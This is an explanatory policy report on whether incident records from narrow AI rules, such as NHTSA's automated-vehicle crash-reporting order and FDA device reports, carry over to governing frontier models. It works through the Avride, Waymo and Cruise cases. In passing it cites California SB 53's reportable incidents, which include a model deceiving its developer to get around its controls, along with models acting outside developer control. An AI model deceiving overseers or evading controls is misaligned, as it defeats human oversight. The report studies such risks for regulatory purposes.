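# Whether narrow AI rules produce evidence useful for governing frontier models

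## Narrow AI rules, frontier models, and what it means for evidence to carry over

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through narrow rules, which are laws or orders that govern AI in a single use or sector, such as driving, medicine or hiring. More recently, some lawmakers have written rules for the most capable AI models, whatever people use them for. Narrow rules are older and far more numerous, and they have produced more records, such as crash reports, recalls, audits, fines and lobbying letters. How useful these records are for governing the most capable models depends on what they contain and how closely those models resemble the systems they cover.

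The American order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles is a typical narrow rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued it in 2021 and has amended it three times. According to NHTSA's guide, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, named manufacturers and operators must report a crash if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was severe enough. For driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road, the crash must involve a death, an air-bag deployment, a trip to hospital, or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The threshold for self-driving systems is lower and includes some property damage. The order covers only driving, so it does not apply to a chatbot in the same car's dashboard.

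A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and is built into many companies' products. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which American writers often call foundation models. In its explanation of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission quotes a similar legal definition, under which the model "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of other systems.

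A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. A statute needs a more precise definition, and California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because this threshold will become outdated, the law has a state department review the definition every year.

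### Why narrow rules are many and frontier rules few

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Only California and New York enacted rules on frontier developers in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026. The 2024 laws were just as narrow. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that many of the 107 AI laws states passed that year dealt with a single abuse: 22 states banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

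Part of the explanation is that states already regulate insurers, schools and employers, so a rule on an insurer's use of AI extends work that an existing office does. *More than 1000 AI bills later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes most of the 2025 bills as concrete problem-solving, such as how agencies should use AI and how to protect consumers and children. A model developer, by contrast, spends enormous sums once and then sells the same model everywhere, which is why Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for a single national rule is strongest for model development.

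Politics has pushed the same way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state proposals failed and the modest ones became law. California's governor vetoed the best-known of the demanding proposals, SB 1047, in 2024 after strong industry opposition. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the White House has opposed state AI laws in general but said it would not target those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, which leaves more room for a chatbot law than for a frontier law.

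### How states and the federal government share lawmaking

Americans live under both state and federal law. Each state has a general power to legislate for its residents, and most law on schools, policing, insurance and professional licences comes from the states. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but these include power over commerce between states, which covers almost any national industry. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law overrides it, which is called preemption. Congress can deliberately preempt state law by passing a statute that bars states from making their own rules on a subject.

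Fu and Phillips-Robins found that, for earlier technologies, Congress rarely preempted a whole policy area and normally replaced state rules with a federal one. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. Congress can replace state rules quickly. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring producers to label genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal act that barred such state rules and substituted a much weaker national standard.

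This division of labour appeals to anyone who wants evidence, because a state that acts first produces a record that other states and Congress can read before they decide. Preemption stops that record from growing, and whether Congress should preempt state AI laws is disputed. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) covered a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported a privacy group's argument that the executive branch cannot override state AI laws itself.

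### What a rule leaves behind

Narrow rules produce incident data, enforcement records, and industry responses. Incident data are reports of things that went wrong. Enforcement records cover the investigations an agency opened, the recalls and fines that followed, and the complaints it did not pursue. Industry responses are whatever firms did because a rule existed or was expected, such as redesigning products, leaving a market, suing, or lobbying. Evidence of these responses is scattered and easy to overlook, but it can matter a great deal. When a number of states considered food-labelling bills in the late 1980s, manufacturers who feared differing state requirements lobbied Congress for one national rule, a response that no incident database would have predicted.

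Any of this material can contain two kinds of evidence, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Evidence about the technology shows how AI systems fail, how often, and with what harm. For example, a crash report may give the type of road, the object the car hit and the injuries. Evidence about the rule shows how firms and agencies behave under a legal duty, including whether firms report and comply and whether agencies check and punish. Bommasani and colleagues give an example of this second kind from vaccine safety, where some research suggests that compliance is low even when reporting adverse reactions is mandatory.

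NHTSA's crash data are evidence about both automated cars and the rule that requires companies to report crashes. They show where and how the cars crash, and also that companies sometimes filed driver-assistance crashes as self-driving crashes, and the reverse. In 2025 the agency stopped requiring monthly reports from firms with nothing to report, and it mostly stopped collecting reports of the same crash from several firms. An official designing a reporting duty for frontier developers can use these lessons about reporting, because they don't depend on language models resembling cars.

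Lessons about a technology carry over only as far as the new system fails in the way the old one did. For lessons about a rule to carry over, the firms need only have similar knowledge and similar reasons to speak up or keep quiet, but even that condition may not hold. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data may learn of a crash almost at once, while a carmaker without such data may never hear of it unless the owner calls. A frontier developer is somewhere between the two. It can monitor its own service, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that the signs of an incident may lie with cloud providers, partner companies and other firms' applications, and that no single party sees them all.

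Opinions differ on how much to expect from such records. CSIS sees the states as laboratories whose experiments should inform a federal law. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, want policy to help generate evidence as well as follow it. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, drew lessons for AI from British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, though they grant that no analogy is perfect and that good performance in one setting may reveal little about another. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are warier. They argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for evidence to delay action. Although they object to waiting for evidence, they too want rules that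 bring out information.

### Five questions to put to a record

Whether a given record carries over to a frontier model depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Would a frontier model's failure trip the trigger?
2. Is there a denominator?
3. Can anyone attribute the cause?
4. Is the system in the reports the same version as the one in use now?
5. Does the record bear on rare, very severe harm?

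A rule's trigger is the event that obliges someone to file a report. NHTSA's trigger is a crash, so its data omit collisions that an alert driver prevented. Broader AI laws often require harm too. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions and found that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious property damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and leaves out near misses. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must materially increase catastrophic risk, but it need not injure anyone. A rule that required reports only of injuries would miss such deception whenever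 it hurt no one.

Reporting under frontier AI laws can also miss harms from particular applications. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the California and New York laws capture only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time would probably never appear in reports under either law, even if it runs on a frontier model.

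Suppose the trigger does fit and reports arrive. A count of incidents turns into a rate only if someone knows the amount of use behind it, in miles, patients or conversations. That amount is the denominator. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three things that a raw count mixes together, which one can write as a product:

$$\text{reports} = \text{share of incidents reported} \times \text{amount of use} \times \text{incidents per unit of use}$$

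Only the last factor measures how dangerous the system is. If reports double in a year, the system may have got worse, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have started looking for incidents. NHTSA does not require firms to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it cautions that a firm with more crashes than a rival may have more cars driving more miles.

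Driving has a natural unit of use, but a general-purpose model writes code, drafts letters and gives medical advice, and no single unit covers all of that. Mengesha and colleagues therefore narrow the question. One of their case studies estimates the number of conversations per year in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Their estimate of the harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve entries described individual people and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which were composite accounts. One of those rested on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Because a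 few documents changed what outsiders could count, the increase does not show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

Attribution means deciding whether the AI, the user or something else caused the harm. NHTSA's order sensibly avoids this problem. The automation need only have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and a company must file whether or not it agrees with the account it received. A report therefore shows that the system was in use around the time of the crash, but someone has to investigate whether it was the cause. Aviation has a permanent system for investigating accidents, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies the lack of an equivalent for AI as a basic difference between aviation's records and volunteer-run AI databases. Attribution is harder with general-purpose models because one company trains the model, another builds a product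 on it and a third party types the request. Smakman and Davies note that it can be difficult to tell which of them was responsible for preventing a bad outcome. Under SB 53, harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count as catastrophic risk unless the model materially contributed, so a developer may have to settle the cause before it knows whether it owes the state a report.

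A report on an AI system can also go out of date, because firms update systems after release and people find new uses for them. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the software version in a crash report, and when they do, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the faulty version is still on the road. Developers replace frontier models quickly. The March 2025 list in the California report was out of date by April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. SB 53 requires another public report for each new or "substantially modified" model, though each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Evidence about the rule itself probably stays current longer, because a company's legal department does not change with every release.

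Evidence from narrow rules is hardest to carry over to rare disasters. SB 53 addresses single incidents that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The record under a narrow rule will usually contain no such event, and that absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a disaster were one in twenty every year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of ten years without one (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). Small incidents can provide the missing evidence when the same fault causes both small and large ones. A braking error that dents a bumper at low speed may kill someone at high speed, so minor crashes are informative about fatal ones. It is much less clear that ordinary chatbot mistakes share a cause with, say, a chatbot's help with a biological weapon. Bommasani and colleagues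 argue in the California report that policymakers should look beyond observed harm for such risks, and remark that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. They rely on historical comparison, simulation and direct tests of the models, including one in which o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

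## Crash reports from driver-assistance and self-driving systems

NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated driving since the summer of 2021. The reports have led to investigations and recalls, but they did not reveal a serious fault in Waymo's robotaxis, because it had not caused a crash.

NHTSA required these reports by order rather than by regulation. American vehicle-safety law lets the agency order any person to submit reports, and it used that power on a list of companies in *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order bound each company once NHTSA served it with a copy. Besides Ford, Tesla and Waymo, the list included Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Qualcomm, and the telephone company Verizon. Car owners and drivers have no duties under the order.

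### From a crash to a report

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, a listed company goes through these steps:

1. It receives notice of a crash on a public road in the United States. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company need not have verified it.
2. It checks whether the automation was engaged at any moment between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash.
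3. It checks how serious the crash was. A crash that meets any of the four driver-assistance tests (death, hospital, air bag, vulnerable road user) is serious for either kind of system. For self-driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle needs towing away is serious too.
4. It files a report. Serious crashes are due within five calendar days of notice. Lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles are due by the 15th of the next month, provided the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the self-driving vehicle struck something, or no other vehicle was involved. Lesser crashes of driver-assistance systems need no report.

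The definitions are broad. A car counts as involved in a crash if its braking or steering allegedly caused another car to hit something, even if the first car touched nothing. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the driver took over, or the system disengaged, shortly before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

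### Why NHTSA gave up one-day reports

Reporting deadlines used to be much tighter. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, issued in August 2021, only moved the filing to a new website, but later amendments changed the reporting duties. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) highlights a new five-day deadline for less serious crashes and a revised definition of "engaged". The amendment in effect since 16 June 2025 abolished the one-day report.

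| Version | Death, hospital or vulnerable road user | Only a tow-away or air bag | Other self-driving crashes | Month with nothing to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | Monthly, all crashes | Report required |
| May 2023 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | Monthly, all crashes | Report required |
| June 2025 | 5 days | 5 days (tow-away for self-driving only) | Monthly, with a damage test | No report |

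NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2026 application to the White House budget office to continue collecting crash reports, explains why the agency changed the one-day reporting deadline. The deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. Companies had also argued that haste made the reports less accurate. Most of them already contacted the agency directly after any particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the form.

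According to NHTSA (2026), a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, after the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car. Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

NHTSA now expects about 9,574 reports a year, of which 3,704 concern driver-assistance systems, 5,425 concern self-driving systems, and 445 are updates. The order currently names 106 companies. At roughly two hours a report, the agency estimates that they will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order.

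The agency estimates that its own staff spend much less time reading the reports. It assumes that three quarters of them take an analyst 15 minutes each and the rest take two hours each, for a total of 6,582 hours, or the work of three or four full-time people. Those hours cover only the first screening. Finding out why the cars crashed comes afterwards and takes more work.

### Avride: from sixteen crashes to a recall

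Avride, a small self-driving company, has carried passengers on Uber's platform in Dallas since December 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation into its cars on 6 May 2026. The agency's opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), cites crash reports filed under the order as the reason. It lists 18 reports covering 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, because three of the reports are versions of the same one. One person allegedly suffered a minor injury. An Avride employee was in the driver's seat in every crash.

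NHTSA staff watched video of each crash. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency concluded that the software might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". A police officer attending any one of these crashes would have seen an ordinary city collision. Only someone with all the reports could see the pattern of 16 crashes in five months, from a fleet of about 200 cars, with the same few manoeuvres recurring.

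The recall took another three and a half months. NHTSA sent Avride detailed questions on 26 June. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company re-examined the crashes together with its own records of near misses and automation disengagements. It replied on 7 August, and on 19 August it filed a recall of all 223 systems. The software could veer or merge into the next lane without leaving a safe gap, sometimes so suddenly that the employee had no time to intervene. The order does not require companies to report the near-miss records that helped Avride define this fault.

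It is harder to tell how much the investigation changed on the road. Avride says that updates released between January and March 2026 fixed the fault and that every car had them by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. If so, the investigation produced a public description of the defect, a further update that added a collision warning for the employee, and a legal duty to file progress reports for years.

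The documents also differ on the number of incidents and the software affected. Avride counts 21 incidents, while NHTSA counted 16. Avride describes the recalled software as everything before a release of 14 July 2026. *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, instead lists versions before RC-01-05, the first of the updates that Avride dates to January. The recall covers only sideways movements, not the cars' failure to slow for traffic or avoid stationary objects.

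### Waymo: a fault without a crash

The investigation into Waymo and school buses began with a news story. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless robotaxi stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, close to children who were getting off. The robotaxi hit nothing, so the order did not require a report.

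Mileage data partly made up for the limits of the reports. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. From those figures and its conversations with Waymo, NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, and it opened an investigation on 17 October based on one video.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025, covers 3,067 systems and gives an unusually clear account of the cause. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no trouble with school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, a car waiting at a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It corrected the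 software in every car between 5 and 17 November, before deciding on 2 December to hold a recall.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo to check whether a recall's remedy had worked. NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes of school buses during the 2025 school year. In one Austin case the robotaxi stopped, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. It is unclear whether the software, the operator or the instructions between them were at fault.

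Most incidents came after the fix, but this is weaker evidence than it seems of how often the cars misbehave. The fix was completed about two months after the faulty software's broad release, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. By then a federal agency and at least one school district were also looking for such incidents. The rate per school day or per mile could therefore have fallen sharply. But the later incidents show that the update did not stop the cars from passing buses, and they may have a different cause from the earlier ones. The query is meant to find the cause.

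In its 2026 application, NHTSA says that crash reports help it find defects and check whether companies meet their recall duties. It does not list drafting general standards as a use. In July 2026 the agency planned federal rules on how automated vehicles must behave. Crash reports could help it choose which behaviours to cover, since Avride's reports point to lane changes and obstacles. But a standard based only on crashes would leave out stopping for a school bus.

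### Equal counts, unequal mileage

Two self-driving fleets could each report 50 crashes in a year, even if Fleet A drove 100 million miles, about two million a week, and Fleet B drove 10 million. The order does not record these distances.

| | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Reported crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 50 | 100 million | 0.5 |
| Fleet B | 50 | 10 million | 5 |

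If two companies each reported 50 crashes in a year, Fleet A over 100 million miles and Fleet B over 10 million, the public data file would show the same count for both, though Fleet B had ten times as many reported crashes per mile. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If crashes occur independently, a count of 50 is compatible with a long-run average between about 37 and 66 a year, which is 0.37 to 0.66 crashes per million miles for Fleet A and 3.7 to 6.6 for Fleet B.

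Even with mileage known, comparing how well the fleets drive requires knowing where they drive and what share of their crashes the companies learn about. If Fleet A keeps to motorways and Fleet B drives in city centres at rush hour, Fleet B's five crashes per million miles might be the better performance. If Fleet A's maker learns of only half of its crashes, the true figure is 100 rather than 50, and the rate is one per million miles rather than 0.5.

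These gaps limit what anyone can claim from the data. When NHTSA began to investigate Avride, the company answered that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it from crash reports. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA researcher, used the reports in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* to describe crashes in which self-driving systems had been engaged, and stated that the presentation made no safety claims.

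### What a company has to hear about

Every deadline in the order runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash, which may be long after it happened. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, found that Ford learned from social media of a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain routes, as long as they keep watching the road.

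A post on social media counts as notice because the definition includes any external source, so Ford's duty began when it saw the post. Without the post, the duty would not have begun until a relative, a lawyer or a police officer contacted the company, and the crash might have stayed out of the federal data for months or for good. The crash was fatal, and fatal crashes are presumably the ones the order was most meant to capture.

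The definition is very broad, but it does not require a company to look for crashes. NHTSA explains that after filing a report, a company must pass on any new information it receives but need not take further steps to gather it. Carmakers whose cars send crash data back to them therefore look more dangerous in raw counts. It is unclear whether any company has limited its data collection for this reason, but the order gives companies no reason to collect more.

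NHTSA checks whether companies report the crashes they know about. Its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) records an audit of such reporting that opened in August 2025. An audit can compare a company's internal records with the reports it submits, but it cannot find crashes missing from both.

### The fight over keeping the order

In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending the collection for three years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' main trade association, objected to continuing it in its current form. It argued that the data could not support sound comparisons, partly because mileage was missing. It also argued that a duty that would soon cover most new cars should have gone through the normal rulemaking process, with a published draft and public comment. By the 2025 model year, driver-assistance systems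 of this kind were available in roughly half of new vehicles.

It also complained that NHTSA's estimate of the reporting burden covered only the time it takes to write a report, when a carmaker has to review every crash it hears of to decide whether a report is due. Under an older rule, carmakers sent the agency about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022, most of them presumably unconnected with automation. Screening that many, even at half an hour each, would add 9,000 hours to NHTSA's estimate of 19,208, so the complaint has some merit.

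The Alliance's proposals would shrink the crash record considerably. It wanted NHTSA to stop collecting reports on driver-assistance systems and on minor property damage, and to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation that Europe applies. A five-second window would miss a crash in which the system handed back control eight seconds before impact and the driver never regained it.

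The Alliance argued that other sources would fill the gap, but NHTSA had already explained why they do not. Reports under the older rule do not identify which vehicles had automation, arrive only quarterly, and cover a death only if someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. In its list of changes, the Alliance did not offer to report mileage, although mileage would answer its own objection about context. It said it could support a national data repository if states and cities could not demand reports of their own.

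Safety groups took the opposite position. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, called mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work and supported the agency's proposal. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) noted that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. NHTSA received 14 comments, most of which supported the extension but asked for changes, and it left the order unchanged.

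### Cruise: one incident, two governments

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

The day after the crash, Cruise met federal regulators and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's driverless-car permits. The department later said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the second movement or mentioned that movement, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed that account. After obtaining the full video, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide.

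Federal action was slower but broader. NHTSA opened a defect investigation that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision. The company's written reports under the Standing General Order had also left out the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over those reports. That November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

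California could act within three weeks because it could withdraw Cruise's permit without first proving a defect, but it had no power over the company's cars in Texas or Arizona. NHTSA could get a remedy for the whole fleet, and its order had made Cruise give a written account at the risk of a penalty. The case also weakens one of the agency's reasons for relaxing the deadline in 2025, which was that companies tend to call at once after a bad crash. They do, but how useful a call is depends on how candid the caller is, and the prosecutors' case rested on the written reports.

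The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes how California's department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. The department said that three robotaxis had driven into closed construction zones and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two federal recalls. It reported no collisions or injuries in connection with the closed lanes, so the state had again acted on behaviour that would not have triggered a federal crash report.

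### What carries over to frontier incident reporting

The order's method of naming the companies that must report would suit frontier developers, since there are far fewer of them than the 106 companies on NHTSA's list. Its definition of notice would also suit them, because a developer that must report even unverified allegations cannot wait until an internal inquiry ends. The Ford case suggests adding a duty to look for incidents, which the order lacks. Even with that duty, a developer whose model runs on other companies' systems may depend on social media to learn of incidents as much as Ford did.

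NHTSA's experience with reporting deadlines applies less well to frontier models. Five days is soon enough to report a car crash because the crash is already over, and officials lose little by examining the evidence a week later. A stolen model, or one acting outside its developer's control, could keep doing damage while the report was being written. The case for requiring reports within hours is therefore much stronger for those events than for car crashes, provided that the agency has staff on duty who can act on the reports. NHTSA mostly lacked such staff, which is part of why its one-day reports achieved so little.

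The 30-second window is the order's cleverest feature and the hardest to copy, because it depends on a crash having an exact time. A similar window could work for AI agents that operate computers, where a log shows what the agent did in the minutes before a database was deleted, but not for a model that explained a technique to someone who used it months later.

Waymo's school bus incidents are the best argument for reporting triggers that do not require harm, like those state frontier laws have begun to use. Waymo's own monitoring detected the earliest known incident, but the order did not require the company to report it. Outsiders noticed the problem because a car passing a stopped school bus is easy to film, whereas very little of what a frontier model does happens in public view.

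One finding about the technology itself may apply to frontier models. Waymo's fault appeared when engineers changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, which made an old, harmless feature dangerous. Frontier developers also update models that contain many learned behaviours, and can break one while improving another.

Waymo changed the software in every car within 12 days, but the government took nearly a year to formally ask whether the change had worked. A frontier developer may have replaced its model by then, so a regulator that wants to know whether a fix works would have to ask for the test results along with the fix.

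## Safety reports and recalls of AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and its reporting rule is broader than the federal order on car crashes. Both hospitals and manufacturers must report, and some faults must be reported even if they hurt nobody. Researchers who searched the resulting database for AI failures found fewer than 1,000 reports on more than 800 devices, and often could not tell whether the AI had contributed to the event.

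### How an AI device reaches the market

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends on its intended use. Congress narrowed that definition in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions, including administrative software, wellness apps, electronic patient records and some tools that advise a doctor who can check the reasoning independently.

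The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall in the middle class. Their makers usually apply under a procedure called 510(k), which requires them to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test results to one already legally on sale. A novel device of low or moderate risk can instead use a procedure called De Novo. Devices in the highest class may need full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

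*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026. Successive versions of one product can appear as separate entries. Very few of these devices have gone through trials that measured whether patients did better. A 2026 study by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined an earlier set of 691 devices and found that the public summaries of 660 gave no demographic information about the people whose data the makers had used for testing. With so little evidence before sale, what the FDA learns afterwards is especially important.

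### What has to be reported

A 1995 regulation sets the reporting duty, which *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries that involve a device. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the event calls for urgent action to protect the public. User error and poor labelling count as possible causes, so a report can be due even when the device worked as designed.

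The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Doctors and patients can also submit reports voluntarily. Each report is labeled as a malfunction, injury or death.

The malfunction trigger covers events that the crash order would miss. Babic and colleagues cite the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff watch patients' heart monitors remotely. Both reports about it describe emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Neither failure caused severe harm, but another might. California's frontier law lists the harmless events it covers by type, whereas the FDA's more general test depends on what would happen if the fault recurred. A developer could apply that test to a failure that no legislator had thought of, though the result would depend on the developer's own judgement.

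### 943 reports, mostly about a few products

Babic and colleagues matched MAUDE reports to AI devices through the devices' 510(k) clearances. Their dataset for 2010 to 2023 contains 823 devices and 943 reports. Of those reports, 857 were labelled as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths.

Two products account for 594 of the reports. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in laboratory cultures has 319, most of them about misidentified microbes, and a blood-sugar meter and app from DarioHealth has 275. The study states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. The 98 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the study's table, in which the four largest product categories hold 776 reports, or 82 percent. On either figure, hundreds of AI devices have few reports or none.

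MAUDE's report counts do not show whether the bioMérieux and Dario products are the most dangerous, because the database does not record how often each device is used. People with diabetes may check their blood sugar several times a day, while a hospital may run a specialised scan-reading tool a few times a week. Babic and colleagues add that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting than others. The 691-device study found that AI devices have lower rates of adverse events and recalls than other 510(k) devices, which may mean that they are safer or that their failures are harder to notice.

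The reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations are mostly a weakness of the whole database, but they matter more for AI. A model trained on one population may perform badly on another, and a cluster of errors at a single hospital would be an early sign of this. Nobody can find such a cluster in these 943 reports. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps. Dario told the FDA that one user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and that nobody had answered its follow-up messages in another case.

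### Was it the AI?

Both reports with the death label concern Dario's meter. In November 2018 a woman called the company to say that her husband, a user, had died, and it later emerged that the death was unrelated to the device. In February 2019 a relative reported the death of another user, who had many health problems, and gave no indication that the device was involved. Someone who counted only the labels would find two deaths linked to AI devices, but neither report attributes the death to the meter.

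A case from January 2019 is harder to classify. A patient tested negative on HeartFlow Analysis, a heart disease test that combines software with the work of human analysts. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow investigated, concluded that an analyst had made the mistake, and filed the event as an injury.

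Babic and colleagues consider that label inaccurate because the software was not the cause. The company was arguably right to file the report, since the regulation counts human error. For the patient, the product gave a wrong answer, and it made little difference which part had failed. But a researcher measuring how often the algorithm fails would have to exclude the case, and the only evidence for excluding it is the manufacturer's own investigation.

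The manufacturer's own assessment of a report is often the final one. After Reuters asked about reports on a Medtronic heart monitor, the company said that it had reviewed them all and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, according to an account on Patsnap. It attributed some of the other incidents to data display and "user confusion". When a report said that Samsung Medison's prenatal ultrasound software had mislabelled parts of a fetus, the company responded that the report indicated no safety issue. Both companies may be right, but no independent investigator has checked their claims.

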